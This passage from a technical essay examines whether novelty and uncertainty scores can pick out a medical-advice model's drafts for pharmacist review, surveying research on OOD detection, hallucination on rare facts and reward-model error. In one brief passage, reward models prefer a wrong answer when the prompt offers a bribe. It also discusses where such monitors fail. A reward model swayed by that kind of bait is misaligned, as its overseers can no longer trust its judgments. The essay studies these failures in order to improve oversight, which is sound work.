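| Score | AUROC, new types | New types rejected | AUROC, reworded questions | Reworded questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.70 | 18% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Distance from the main directions of variation | 0.62 | 12% | 0.98 | 89% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.60 | 9% | 0.95 | 73% |
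| SCOPE's logistic regression | 0.45 | 4% | 0.60 | 13% |

Mahalanobis distance rejected every reworded question but fewer than a fifth of the questions that asked for something new. The embeddings were far more sensitive to a change of wording than to a change of request. The researchers chose the layer using different examples for each test, so the two tests may have used different layers, but all three distance scores show the same pattern.

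If the hospital replaced its policy with one that gave the same advice in a different style, most drafts could score as novel and crowd drafts with new medical content off the pharmacists' list. The hospital would have to rebuild the reference set with drafts from the new policy before it could trust the scores again.

Rewording had little effect on SCOPE's logistic regression, but the model was worse than guessing at detecting new types of question. In a separate comparison on the same bank dataset, it reached an AUROC of 0.958. The difference may depend on whether the unsupported questions in the test resembled those used for training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SCOPE's power depends on how representative those training examples are.

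The separate comparison also casts doubt on cosine distance. Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.534 on banking-assistant requests with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whereas Liu and colleagues found 0.891 with the original LLaMA of the same size. The two groups may have divided the requests differently or measured the angle to different things, such as the nearest known text or the average of all known texts. On the 77 types of bank question, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.418 for cosine distance. Another score in their results has exactly the same two figures, so one pair may be a copying error.

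Another of their tests shows that a detector can have a decent AUROC and still produce a useless review list. With newsgroup posts as the familiar text, Mahalanobis distance detected sentence pairs from a logic dataset with an AUROC of 0.84. But none of the sentence pairs scored higher than the top 5% or so of newsgroup posts. An expert reading from the top of the list would have seen only odd newsgroup posts, all of them familiar text.

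### What the benchmarks measure

Most of the near-perfect results above come from tests in which the unfamiliar text is taken from another dataset. Datasets differ in many ways besides their subject matter, and a detector can score well by detecting any of those differences.

Length alone can be enough to separate familiar from unfamiliar text. Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring texts by their total probability, without averaging over tokens. With newsgroup posts as the familiar text and film reviews as the unfamiliar text, the AUROC was 0.008. The researchers traced this to length, since the newsgroup posts are much longer and every extra token lowers a text's total probability. Reversing the ranking would have given an AUROC of 0.992. A program that treated short texts as unfamiliar might therefore have done about as well as the best detectors without representing the texts' meaning.

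Word counts are also often enough to recognise unfamiliar text. Arora and colleagues, in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, trained a classifier on word counts from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar text. It reached an AUROC of at least 0.967 on all 12 pairs of datasets in which the domain changed, but only 0.720 when the unfamiliar texts were news stories from the same publication about other topics. Detectors could therefore do very well on most of these pairs using vocabulary alone, though this doesn't prove that they rely on it.

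Ganguly and colleagues report some of the most impressive recent results, but their tests have the same weakness. Their detector embeds each text with three current embedding models and measures how it fits among neighbouring safe texts. When set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in one collection of tweets, it flagged 2.0% of safe texts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. But the safe texts were mostly instructions written for AI assistants, so the detector may have been separating instructions from tweets. Adding harmless tweets to the safe texts would help settle this. The researchers also report 75% fewer false refusals than traditional methods on a benchmark of harmless requests, which suggests that the detector doesn't rely on the source alone. Some of its measurements compare a text with others in the same test batch, so a text's score can depend on which other texts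 are in the batch.

*Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) criticised image benchmarks that treat another dataset as the unfamiliar data, and argued that detection is well motivated only when the meaning changes. Arora and colleagues similarly noted that users rarely send a text system input intended for a completely different task. The 2019 argument goes too far for expert review, because LeVine and colleagues' reward model was less accurate on translated responses even though their meaning stayed the same. A hospital collecting labels for its reward model might therefore want experts to review some translated responses.

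Some newer benchmarks include several levels of difficulty. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a software library for classifying requests, tests detectors on four levels of unfamiliar text: types of request closely related to the known ones, less closely related types from the same dataset, requests from another dataset, and gibberish. Reporting each level separately would keep high scores on gibberish from hiding low scores on closely related requests. But even the hardest level contains requests written by people rather than answers produced by a language model.

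### A test for expert review

None of these studies tests the hospital's task, which is to find new medical content among thousands of drafts that one policy wrote for real patients. A suitable test would use only those drafts, so that familiar and novel ones have the same author and format. Experts would have to label whether each draft's medical content is new, because the draft's source would no longer show this.

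The hospital could fix the reference set on 1 June and take its test drafts from the following weeks. Two pharmacists would compare each test draft with the most similar drafts in the reference set, without seeing its novelty score. Each would decide independently whether it makes a medical point that none of the earlier drafts makes, and would record unusual wording or layout as a different kind of novelty. The hospital should use a keyword search as well as the tested embedding to find the similar drafts. If the pharmacists saw only the drafts that the embedding placed nearby, they might overlook an earlier draft that makes the same point in other words, and the test would not detect the embedding's mistake.

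The two pharmacists can read 200 drafts a week between them, so labelling 300 drafts would take three weeks if both read every draft. If few drafts are really new, a random sample of 300 may contain only a handful of them. The hospital could sample high-scoring drafts more often and correct for this by weighting each draft by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the pharmacists often disagree about what is new, a low AUROC may reflect unclear labels as much as a poor detector.

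The hospital could add pairs of drafts, one that rewords an approved draft and one that keeps the original wording except for a single changed medical fact. A score that measures substance should rank the draft with the changed fact above the reworded one. Mahalanobis distance would probably fail this test, judging by SCOPE's results on reworded questions.

The hospital should also run simple comparisons, such as ranking drafts by length or rare words. If length alone gave an AUROC of 0.85, there would be little reason to build a more complicated embedding score that reached 0.87. The hospital should report how many of each week's top 200 drafts contain new medical content, as well as the AUROC.

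## Whether unfamiliar outputs are more often wrong

Finding new medical content helps the pharmacists catch errors only if drafts that contain it are wrong more often. We would expect this because a model learns a subject less well when its training data contains little about it. If the policy has trained on ten thousand pages about ibuprofen and three about a drug approved last month, its advice on ibuprofen is more likely to be right than its advice on the new drug.

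A novel draft can still be correct, perhaps because the new drug works like several older ones or because the prompt includes its leaflet. Familiar drafts can also contain errors, as in the reply that recommends vitamin C for colds.

### Rare facts

The best evidence that unfamiliar outputs are more often wrong comes from factual questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question in a trivia dataset. A document was relevant if it mentioned the main entities in both the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

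People who answered similar questions with the background text in front of them did best on the rarest facts, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to some of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so training on those documents probably caused the higher accuracy.

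When the two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned just one of them no longer correlated with accuracy. A draft can therefore be risky even if the policy was trained on plenty of text about the drug and plenty about the condition, but little that mentions both. A novelty score might miss such a draft because each part of it is familiar.

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts competitively. Newer models have learned rare facts much better than that estimate implied. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that originally led up to it. They counted it as recalled if the model could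 also answer four separate questions about it. These were the results for Gemini-3-Pro:

| | Most-visited 20% of pages | Least-visited 20% of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning first | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts recalled with reasoning | About 96% | About 83% |

The link between rarity and error persists in this model, but reasoning reduces the gap from 21 percentage points to about 13.

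Calderon and colleagues also found that the wording of a question had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. The SCOPE tests showed that distance scores are very sensitive to wording, so a reworded question can look novel without being harder to answer.

Other recent results vary by model and task. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped entities by popularity, measured by how many statements the database Wikidata holds about them. The share of DeepSeek V3.2's claims that were correct rose from 37% for the least popular group to 48% for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's share stayed between 43% and 46%. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with two scientists as candidate answers. One GPT model was wrong 5.1% of the time when at least one of the scientists was in the top 1% by fame, and 10.9% otherwise.

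The study closest to the hospital's work found almost no link between how common a medical concept is and how often models hallucinate when coding it. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examines how language models assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard list of medical concepts, and estimates each concept's frequency from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. The correlation between frequency and hallucination rate was −0.0386, so frequency explained only about 0.15% of the variation. The study used Pearson's correlation, which captures straight-line relationships and could understate one like BLOOM's, where accuracy rose gradually with each tenfold increase in documents. Frequency in discharge summaries may also differ from frequency in the models' training data. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that drafts about rare conditions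 contain most of the errors.

### Guessing and declining

A model that doesn't know the answer to a question makes a false statement only if it answers anyway. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on trivia questions, including unfamiliar ones that it usually got wrong before fine-tuning. When they trained it on the correct answers to all the questions, it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When they replaced the answers to the unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", it instead said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar. The same number of "I don't know" labels did not have this effect when they weren't matched to unfamiliar questions.

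How strongly novelty is linked to error therefore depends on how a developer fine-tunes the model. If the next version declines to answer more often, the hospital's most novel drafts could change from false answers to harmless refusals while their novelty scores stay the same.

Models have internal signals that could support such refusals. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active almost exclusively on names a model could recall facts about, and others that were active on names it couldn't. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made a small chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar entities, and it could be made to invent facts about a nonexistent basketball player by strengthening a "known" feature.

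Anthropic found that its Claude model declines to answer by default. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that circuits for known entities can override that default, sometimes wrongly. If the hospital's model works similarly, its riskiest drafts may be about drugs whose names it recognises but about which it has learned little. These drafts could get middling novelty scores, while refusals about unknown drugs get the highest.

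A model can also recognise a name and still get the facts wrong. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish language models about famous, obscure and invented athletes. Measures of activation concentration separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.94 in every model. But under a strict judge, the smallest model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest about only 19. A more lenient judge accepted the smallest model's answers about 6 athletes and the largest model's about 33.

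The activation measures separated right from wrong answers about the famous athletes no better than the model's uncertainty about its first token did. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed in meaning worked better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. The models gave only two refusals and one hedged reply among 2,520 answers about all three kinds of athlete.

### Quality ratings for summaries

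Ren and colleagues tested whether a novelty score predicts the quality of whole outputs. They wanted to use it for selective generation, in which a system shows an output only if it is likely to be good. They took 100 summaries from each of four datasets, all written by the summariser trained on BBC articles. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5, and the researchers divided the median rating by 5. Average quality was 0.698 for BBC articles, 0.624 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 0.450 for Reddit stories and 0.376 for chat dialogues. Quality was lower on the unfamiliar datasets, and much lower on the two furthest from news.

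The researchers then calculated the Kendall correlation between each score and the ratings. This measure considers every pair of summaries and subtracts the share of pairs that the score and the ratings put in opposite orders from the share they put in the same order. A value of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means identical rankings. In these results, a positive value means that less novel or less perplexing summaries had better ratings:

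| Score | All four datasets | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance of the article | 0.336 | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance of the summary | 0.385 | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Perplexity | 0.300 | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 |
| Perplexity and summary distance combined | 0.415 | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 |

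With all four datasets pooled, the summary's distance predicted quality better than perplexity did. Its correlation with quality was 0.385, which means that, ignoring ties, it ranked about 69% of pairs correctly. But about three-quarters of the pairs among the 400 summaries are of summaries from different datasets. The datasets differed so much in average quality that a score could rank many of these pairs correctly just by identifying the dataset.

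The article's distance did little more than separate the summariser's own domain from others. Its correlation was 0.336 overall but close to zero within three of the four datasets. The summary's distance also mostly separated domains, and gave little indication of which BBC summaries were bad. Its correlation among BBC summaries was 0.053, which corresponds to ranking about 53% of pairs correctly and, with only 100 summaries, is indistinguishable from guessing.

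The out-of-distribution score was more useful within the unfamiliar datasets, and on chat dialogues it was far better than perplexity. The summariser's failures on unfamiliar text, such as its stock phrase about copyright, may explain this. Most of the hospital's drafts come from one domain, so the BBC result is probably the better guide to an ordinary week. The chat result might apply if a new clinic began sending very different questions.

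Ren and colleagues also combined the two scores by adding each summary's percentile ranks for perplexity and novelty. The sum had a correlation of 0.415 across all four datasets, higher than either score alone. On BBC summaries, its correlation was 0.250, slightly below the 0.256 for perplexity alone. The best single score on BBC summaries, with a correlation of 0.337, came from a model that checked whether the article supported the summary. The hospital could similarly check each draft against the drug's leaflet.

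Novelty was a weaker guide to the quality of translations, measured with an automatic score called BLEURT. The translation's relative distance had a correlation with quality of 0.086 within the training domain and 0.170 across all the test data, compared with 0.309 and 0.286 for perplexity. The relative distance separated a 2014 set of news sentences from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.786, but the translations of the unfamiliar sentences scored higher on BLEURT, averaging 0.731 against 0.674. The familiar translations scored slightly higher on BLEU, an older measure. By either measure, an expert who read the most novel translations first would have spent much of the time on good ones.

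### Questions outside a system's scope

An unfamiliar question can lead to a reply that is true but unhelpful. Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, studied systems that retrieve stored material before a language model writes a reply. They tested one system on COVID-19 vaccines and another on substance use. For the vaccine system, they compared 150 ordinary questions with 150 out-of-scope ones, taken from an attack on a real chatbot by users of the forum 4chan. The substance-use test had 75 of each. Two people rated each reply from 1 to 5:

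| Rating | Ordinary questions | Out-of-scope questions |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, vaccines | 4.71 | 4.37 |
| Correctness, vaccines | 4.43 | 4.38 |
| Relevance, substance use | 3.03 | 2.31 |
| Correctness, substance use | 4.33 | 4.09 |

Relevance fell significantly in both tests, while the differences in correctness were not statistically significant. Correctness may still have been affected, since its drop of 0.24 points for substance use had a p-value of 0.064, and a larger sample might have confirmed it. A language model's ratings of the same replies also showed lower relevance and almost unchanged correctness.

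The researchers then ran an OOD detector on the vaccine questions. It wrongly flagged 16 of the 150 ordinary questions. Replies to those 16 averaged 3.75 for correctness, compared with 4.39 for replies to the ordinary questions it accepted. Ordinary questions that look unusual may therefore get worse answers, although 16 is a very small sample. Among the out-of-scope questions, correctness was almost the same whether the detector flagged them (4.30) or missed them (4.34).

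How much the pharmacists gain from reading unusual drafts first depends on what they count as an error. They may find more to reject if they count drafts that don't address the patient's question, but these results give them much less reason to read in that order if they look only for false medical statements.

### Familiar and wrong

The vitamin C reply is an imitative falsehood, a false statement that a model learns because it is common in the training data. The benchmark TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021, asks questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. The larger models they tested were generally less truthful than the smaller ones. That trend may not hold for current models, which are far more capable. But the mechanism reverses the usual link between unfamiliarity and error, because more training text makes the error more likely.

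A model can also give a wrong answer by relying on a true association that doesn't answer the question. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama has strong ties to Chicago but was born in Honolulu. To find such errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

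They divided the subjects into three groups by how many views their Wikipedia pages received. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the answers in the least and most popular groups were:

| Answers | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |

Errors were about twice as common for the least popular subjects, which supports using novelty. But associated errors were far more common for the most popular subjects, where they made up 29% of all errors. They were also hard to detect from the model's internal states. Existing methods separated them from correct answers with AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors. After the model was trained to refuse, it declined 82% of questions that had led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that had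 led to associated ones.

A policy could make an associated error by giving the usual dose of a common drug to a patient with kidney disease, who needs less. The drug and the dose would both be familiar, and the policy's hidden states might closely resemble those for a correct draft.

Errors on familiar topics can also be confident and persistent. *DECK* (2026) classifies errors by how consistently a model repeats them and how confident it is. For popular entities, "entrenched" errors were the largest group in all three models tested, at 53% to 87%, though these percentages are rough because the sample had only 45 items. For rare entities, the largest group was confabulation, at 38% to 50%. A second model may not catch an entrenched error if both models learned it from the same web pages.

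The medical-coding study found that a few hallucinated codes appeared again and again, while many others appeared only a few times each. The hospital's review loop would soon treat the frequently repeated mistakes as familiar.

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, measured familiarity directly by counting how often short word sequences from each question and answer occurred in a model's public training data of 1.3 trillion tokens. On open-ended questions, the counts for the question predicted a correct answer with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The relationship for answers was nonlinear, and answers that were very frequent in the training data were often wrong, which the researchers attribute to memorised or templated text. The model's own probability for its answer was a better predictor in every dataset.

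### Why detecting novelty isn't detecting errors

Li and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution detection methods are fundamentally flawed because they measure unusual features or uncertainty about labels, when users want to know whether an input came from a different distribution. Distance scores measure whether the input's features are unusual, and confidence scores measure whether the model is unsure which label to choose. Neither score would be enough to identify errors even if it did establish where the input came from, because a model may correctly answer an input from a different distribution.

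Li and colleagues note that people often want a model to cope with mild changes, such as images from a different hospital, rather than merely flag them. Training a model to flag unusual inputs can make it worse at coping with mild changes. When the researchers trained an image classifier to be uncertain about unusual pictures, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones fell by more than 10%.

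Even a perfect novelty detector could miss most errors. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's 20,000 drafts concern new drugs and 50 of those (5%) are wrong, as are 350 (about 1.8%) of the other 19,000. A detector that flags exactly the drafts about new drugs has an AUROC of 1.0 for novelty. If the pharmacists read 200 of the flagged drafts, they will find about 10 errors, compared with about 4 in a random sample of 200. But the detector misses 350 of the 400 errors, and its AUROC for errors is only 0.54.

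A novelty score can be useful without identifying errors by itself if it works where other checks fail. In Ren and colleagues' results, perplexity predicted quality better than the summary's distance on BBC summaries, but distance was the better predictor on chat dialogues. A hospital could therefore rely on confidence for ordinary drafts and give novelty more weight for drafts far from any its policy has encountered.

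Zhang and colleagues' study of training-data counts gives this reply some support. On one dataset, a simple decision tree based on the answer's probability detected hallucinations with 58.8% accuracy, while a plain threshold on that probability reached 64.2%. Adding the counts and the question's own probability to the tree raised its accuracy to 72.7%. On the other two datasets, the same kind of tree gained less than two percentage points.

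This reply justifies using novelty to find parts of the traffic where other checks are unreliable. It doesn't justify ranking ordinary drafts by novelty, since the combined score did no better than perplexity on BBC summaries. The hospital could find out which case applies by having pharmacists judge a random sample of drafts, then calculating the correlation between novelty and error both overall and within each type of question. If the correlation is strong overall but disappears within each type, the score is only identifying error-prone subjects. A list of those subjects would do that more simply, at least until a new one appeared.

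## Whether distance from preference data predicts reward model error

A reward model can make errors on both correct and incorrect drafts. It might give a low reward to correct advice about a new drug or a high reward to a draft that recommends a dangerous dose. If the hospital reviews drafts to improve its reward model, it needs to know whether these errors are more common on drafts far from the preference data.

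### What preferences reveal about rewards

A reward model usually computes the reward as a weighted sum, r = φᵀe, of the numbers in e, its final embedding of a prompt and draft. The learned weights φ form the model's last layer, called a linear head.

Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a pharmacist prefers draft A to draft B is

1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

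The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and 88% when the gap is 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the pharmacists' choices as probable as possible. Adding 5 to every reward would not change these probabilities, so preferences determine only the differences between rewards.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the data underdetermine the inferred reward outside the cases they cover. For example, if no preference pair concerns injections, many sets of weights could fit the pairs equally well but score drafts on injections differently.

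### A bound from the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, turn this idea into a limit on the error for each draft. They reason that the language model learned its features from a huge amount of text, while the head's weights depend strictly on the preference data. The weights should therefore be least reliable in directions that the preference data rarely cover. The derivation has three steps:

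1. Add up the outer products of the training embeddings, M = λI + Σ eeᵀ, counting both responses in every pair. The small positive number λ ensures that M has an inverse.
2. Show that, with high probability, the learned weights φ̂ and the true weights φ* satisfy (φ̂ − φ*)ᵀM(φ̂ − φ*) ≤ b². This allows only small errors in well-covered directions and larger ones elsewhere.
3. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the reward error that the weights cause, eᵀ(φ̂ − φ*).

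The result is

|true reward − estimated reward| ≤ b√(eᵀM⁻¹e) + constant.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for advice about tablets and one for advice about injections. The training set has 100 embeddings at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). With λ = 1, M has 101 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new tablet draft at (1, 0) scores √(1/101), or about 0.10, and an injection draft at (0, 1) scores √(1/2), or about 0.71.

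If the learned weights are wrong by 0.05 for tablets and 0.5 for injections, b must be at least 0.87. Ignoring the constant, the formula then limits the error to 0.09 for the tablet draft and 0.61 for the injection draft. The actual errors are 0.05 and 0.5.

The score resembles Mahalanobis distance but measures from the origin instead of the mean. A draft at (0.1, 0) is unlike any training example but scores only 0.01, because a wrong weight has little effect on the predicted reward for such a short vector. The score also falls as data accumulate. If the hospital collected four times as many similar preference pairs, these scores would roughly halve, while Mahalanobis distances would stay about the same.

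### What the bound leaves out

When a draft's score is high, the reward model's error on it can be large but isn't necessarily. The weight for injections might happen to be right, and then the reward model would judge injection drafts perfectly despite their score of 0.71.

In the proof, the constant also replaces a term that varies between drafts but has a fixed upper limit. Zhang and colleagues drop the constant when they compare drafts, so their ranking could be wrong where this term varies a lot. The theorem also assumes an infinitely wide network, which they defend by citing the success of similar assumptions in other research on language models.

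A bigger problem is that the bound assumes the embedding's features are good. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, one for reassuring tone and one for accuracy. Of 100 training replies, 50 are reassuring and accurate, at (1, 1), and 50 are neither, at (−1, −1). With λ = 1, another reply at (1, 1) scores 0.10. A reassuring but inaccurate reply at (1, −1) scores 1.41, because the data can't show whether people preferred the tone or the accuracy. A pharmacist would be likely to see that reply, as the hospital wants.

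But if the language model has merged tone and accuracy into a single number, the accurate and inaccurate replies have the same embedding, and both score 0.10. The misleading feature lies inside the region the preference data cover, so the score does not flag the inaccurate reply.

The bound also assumes that the labels are noisy evidence of the true reward. If the people who labelled the preference data believed that vitamin C prevents colds, more labels would lower the score while strengthening the reward model's preference for answers that repeat the myth. The hospital could find this error only by having someone better informed check familiar drafts.

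### Single drafts or pairs

Preferences determine only reward differences, which is one reason to measure distance on pairs rather than single texts. Suppose the first number in every embedding is 1, perhaps because every text is a reply to a patient. This number cancels in every comparison, so the preferences contain no information about its weight. Yet with 100 preference pairs and λ = 1, M has 201 in that position, which makes this direction look extremely well covered.

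A matrix built from the differences within pairs avoids this mistake:

H = λI + Σ (e_A − e_B)(e_A − e_B)ᵀ.

The shared number contributes nothing to this sum. The hospital could then estimate the uncertainty in a comparison of two new drafts with √((e_A − e_B)ᵀH⁻¹(e_A − e_B)).

The right score depends on how the hospital uses the reward model. If the model picks the better of two drafts for the same patient, the pairwise score matches the task. If it holds back every draft with a reward below a threshold, the hospital needs an absolute reward, which it can't get from preferences alone. The hospital could compare each draft with an approved reply to the same question and measure the distance between the two.

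Zhang and colleagues' training method, AdvPO, does something similar. It trains the policy to do well under the least favourable weights that satisfy the constraint in step 2, and measures the policy's reward relative to a set of acceptable reference responses. However, it still builds M from single responses.

### A test against known rewards

Human preference data doesn't include a true numerical reward, so Zhang and colleagues created one. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated it as the "gold" standard. They used it to relabel the preference data, deliberately made 30% of the labels wrong, and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the result. On validation data, the smaller model matched the labels 69% of the time for dialogues and 76% for summaries of Reddit posts.

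Next, they trained a policy against the smaller model for 1,500 steps, with no penalty for drifting from its starting point. Every 10 steps they recorded both models' rewards and the uncertainty score. On both datasets, the score rose as the gap between the two rewards grew. Another common measure of uncertainty, the disagreement among three separate 3-billion-parameter reward models, followed the gap less closely, especially for summaries.

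They also tried a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. It performed similarly on dialogues. On summaries, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, although the two rewards were still close.

This is good evidence that distance can reveal when a reward model is becoming unreliable during training. It is weaker evidence that distance can help choose the hospital's 200 drafts. Zhang and colleagues show the relationship in plots and give no correlation coefficient. Both the score and the reward gap tend to rise as training continues, so they could be correlated over time even if the score couldn't identify the misjudged drafts within a single week. The gold model also comes from the same language model family as the smaller one, and the test can't detect mistakes that both make.

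The score did improve training on real human preferences. When Zhang and colleagues reduced each response's reward according to its score, the resulting policy's summaries beat those from ordinary training on 50% of 100 prompts and lost on 30%. AdvPO's summaries won on 75% and lost on 18%, but part of that gain came from the reference responses. Against ordinary training that also used them, AdvPO won on only 55% and lost on 39%. On 200 dialogue prompts, AdvPO won on 31% against ordinary training, lost on 20%, and tied on the rest.

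AdvPO's penalty wouldn't help the hospital rank drafts, because it applies to the policy's average embedding and the review team needs a score for each draft. With M from the tablet example, drafts at (0, 1) and (0, −1) each score 0.71, but their average, (0, 0), scores 0. Zhang and colleagues prove that averaging first makes the method less pessimistic than penalising each response.

### Other languages and subjects

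In LeVine and colleagues' translation experiment, unfamiliar responses reduced a reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. The researchers also measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, and tried to detect the translated text:

| Translated text | Calibration error | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | – |
| Prompts | 10.8% | 0.63 |
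| Responses | 20.0% | 0.73 |
| Both | 19.8% | 0.77 |

The reward model was also less well calibrated on translated responses. It was overconfident on lightly scrambled responses, which is a problem for a distance score because the score would rank those responses below heavily scrambled ones for review.

The detector in the last column was an energy score, which uses the rewards of both responses and no distances:

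−log(exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Rewards of 2 and 1 give an energy of −2.31, and rewards of −2 and −3 give 1.69. The second pair looks more unfamiliar, even though the reward gap, and so the model's confidence, is the same. Two poor but ordinary replies could therefore look as novel as two replies unlike the training data. The score also depends on the overall level of the rewards, which the preference data don't determine.

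A large change of subject can reduce a reward model's accuracy surprisingly little. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) created 69 distribution shifts to test whether reward models learn to judge how well a response follows instructions. A 30-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to judge answers to Python programming tasks picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

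The same kind of model often failed on examples designed to expose particular weaknesses. One simplified example asks for an animal that barks and tells the model not to answer in capitals, even though answering in capitals would earn it $100. Reward models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions often preferred the wrong answer when the prompt offered such a bribe. Even methods that draw on the model's internal representations did about as badly as guessing, or worse, on six of the 15 hardest shifts.

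Clymer and colleagues found that the reward models typically preferred responses with low perplexity. This preference for natural-sounding text partly explains both results. It works across subjects when the worse answer also sounds less natural, but fails when the wrong answer sounds more natural. The vitamin C reply could earn a high reward for this reason.

Their measure of success, "elicitation", also separates a lack of ability from a failure to apply it. It is the reward model's accuracy divided by the accuracy it reaches after fine-tuning on the new task. A model that scores 60% on unfamiliar questions and could reach 80% with suitable labels has an elicitation of 75%. For the hospital, low elicitation would mean that labels are likely to help. If fine-tuning barely improves accuracy, the reward model may lack the medical knowledge, and labeling more similar drafts could be a poor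 use of the pharmacists' time.

Abbas and colleagues chose a case where a change of subject did affect the reward model's accuracy. Starling-RM-7B-alpha picked the better response in 98.0% of chat comparisons but only 58.0% of reasoning comparisons (mathematics and code). They trained a classifier on the model's final embeddings to distinguish the two categories, and it was 94.8% accurate. In an equal mixture of the two, reviewing the comparisons it labelled as reasoning would reveal far more errors than reviewing the rest.

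But the researchers already knew which category the reward model was weak in. The classifier recognises mathematics and code, and its accuracy at this doesn't show whether it could identify the 42% of reasoning comparisons that the reward model got wrong.

### Comparing measures of uncertainty

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to measure a reward model's uncertainty. The Bayesian linear head, which is closely related to the AdvPO score, builds the matrix H from the differences within preference pairs, then gives each individual response an uncertainty of √(eᵀH⁻¹e). The other three methods measure how much predictions vary across different heads, sets of fine-tuned weights, or random changes to one network.

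The full Bayesian method gives more weight to pairs with similar rewards, because an obvious choice provides little information. A pair with equal rewards should count about 14 times as much as one whose rewards differ by 4. The researchers leave out these weights to save computation, so H can make a direction look well covered even when most of its comparisons were easy.

They trained the methods on three preference datasets, with about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, and tested them on a separate benchmark. Each method gives a reward plus or minus a margin. A comparison counts as confident if the two responses' ranges don't overlap. The ranking score is

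CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect comparisons, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, 600 of them confidently, and is confident in 50 of its 200 errors, its score is 600/840 − 50/360 = 0.58.

The Bayesian linear head had the best score in most settings, but it did worse than the group of separate heads on one of the three training datasets. *RewardUQ* therefore makes no definite recommendation. The choice and size of the starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that kept the embeddings fixed, including the Bayesian head, did much better when they started from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. When they started from a general language model, they did worse than methods that also adjusted that model. Gains diminished as models got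 larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

These results support the concern about features, since the same formula worked much better on embeddings already trained to judge responses. The hospital should probably choose a good reward model before it spends time comparing distance formulas. The ranking score also increases with accuracy, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the uncertainty locates errors better. The study didn't test any of the methods during policy training.

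Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, tested the link between uncertainty and error more directly. They took responses to 2,000 held-out prompts, discarded those whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold, and found that their reward models were more accurate on the rest. They measured uncertainty by each model's predicted variance or by disagreement between three models, so the result doesn't establish that distance would work as well. The hospital could test these uncertainty scores against distance.

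### Rare wrong answers

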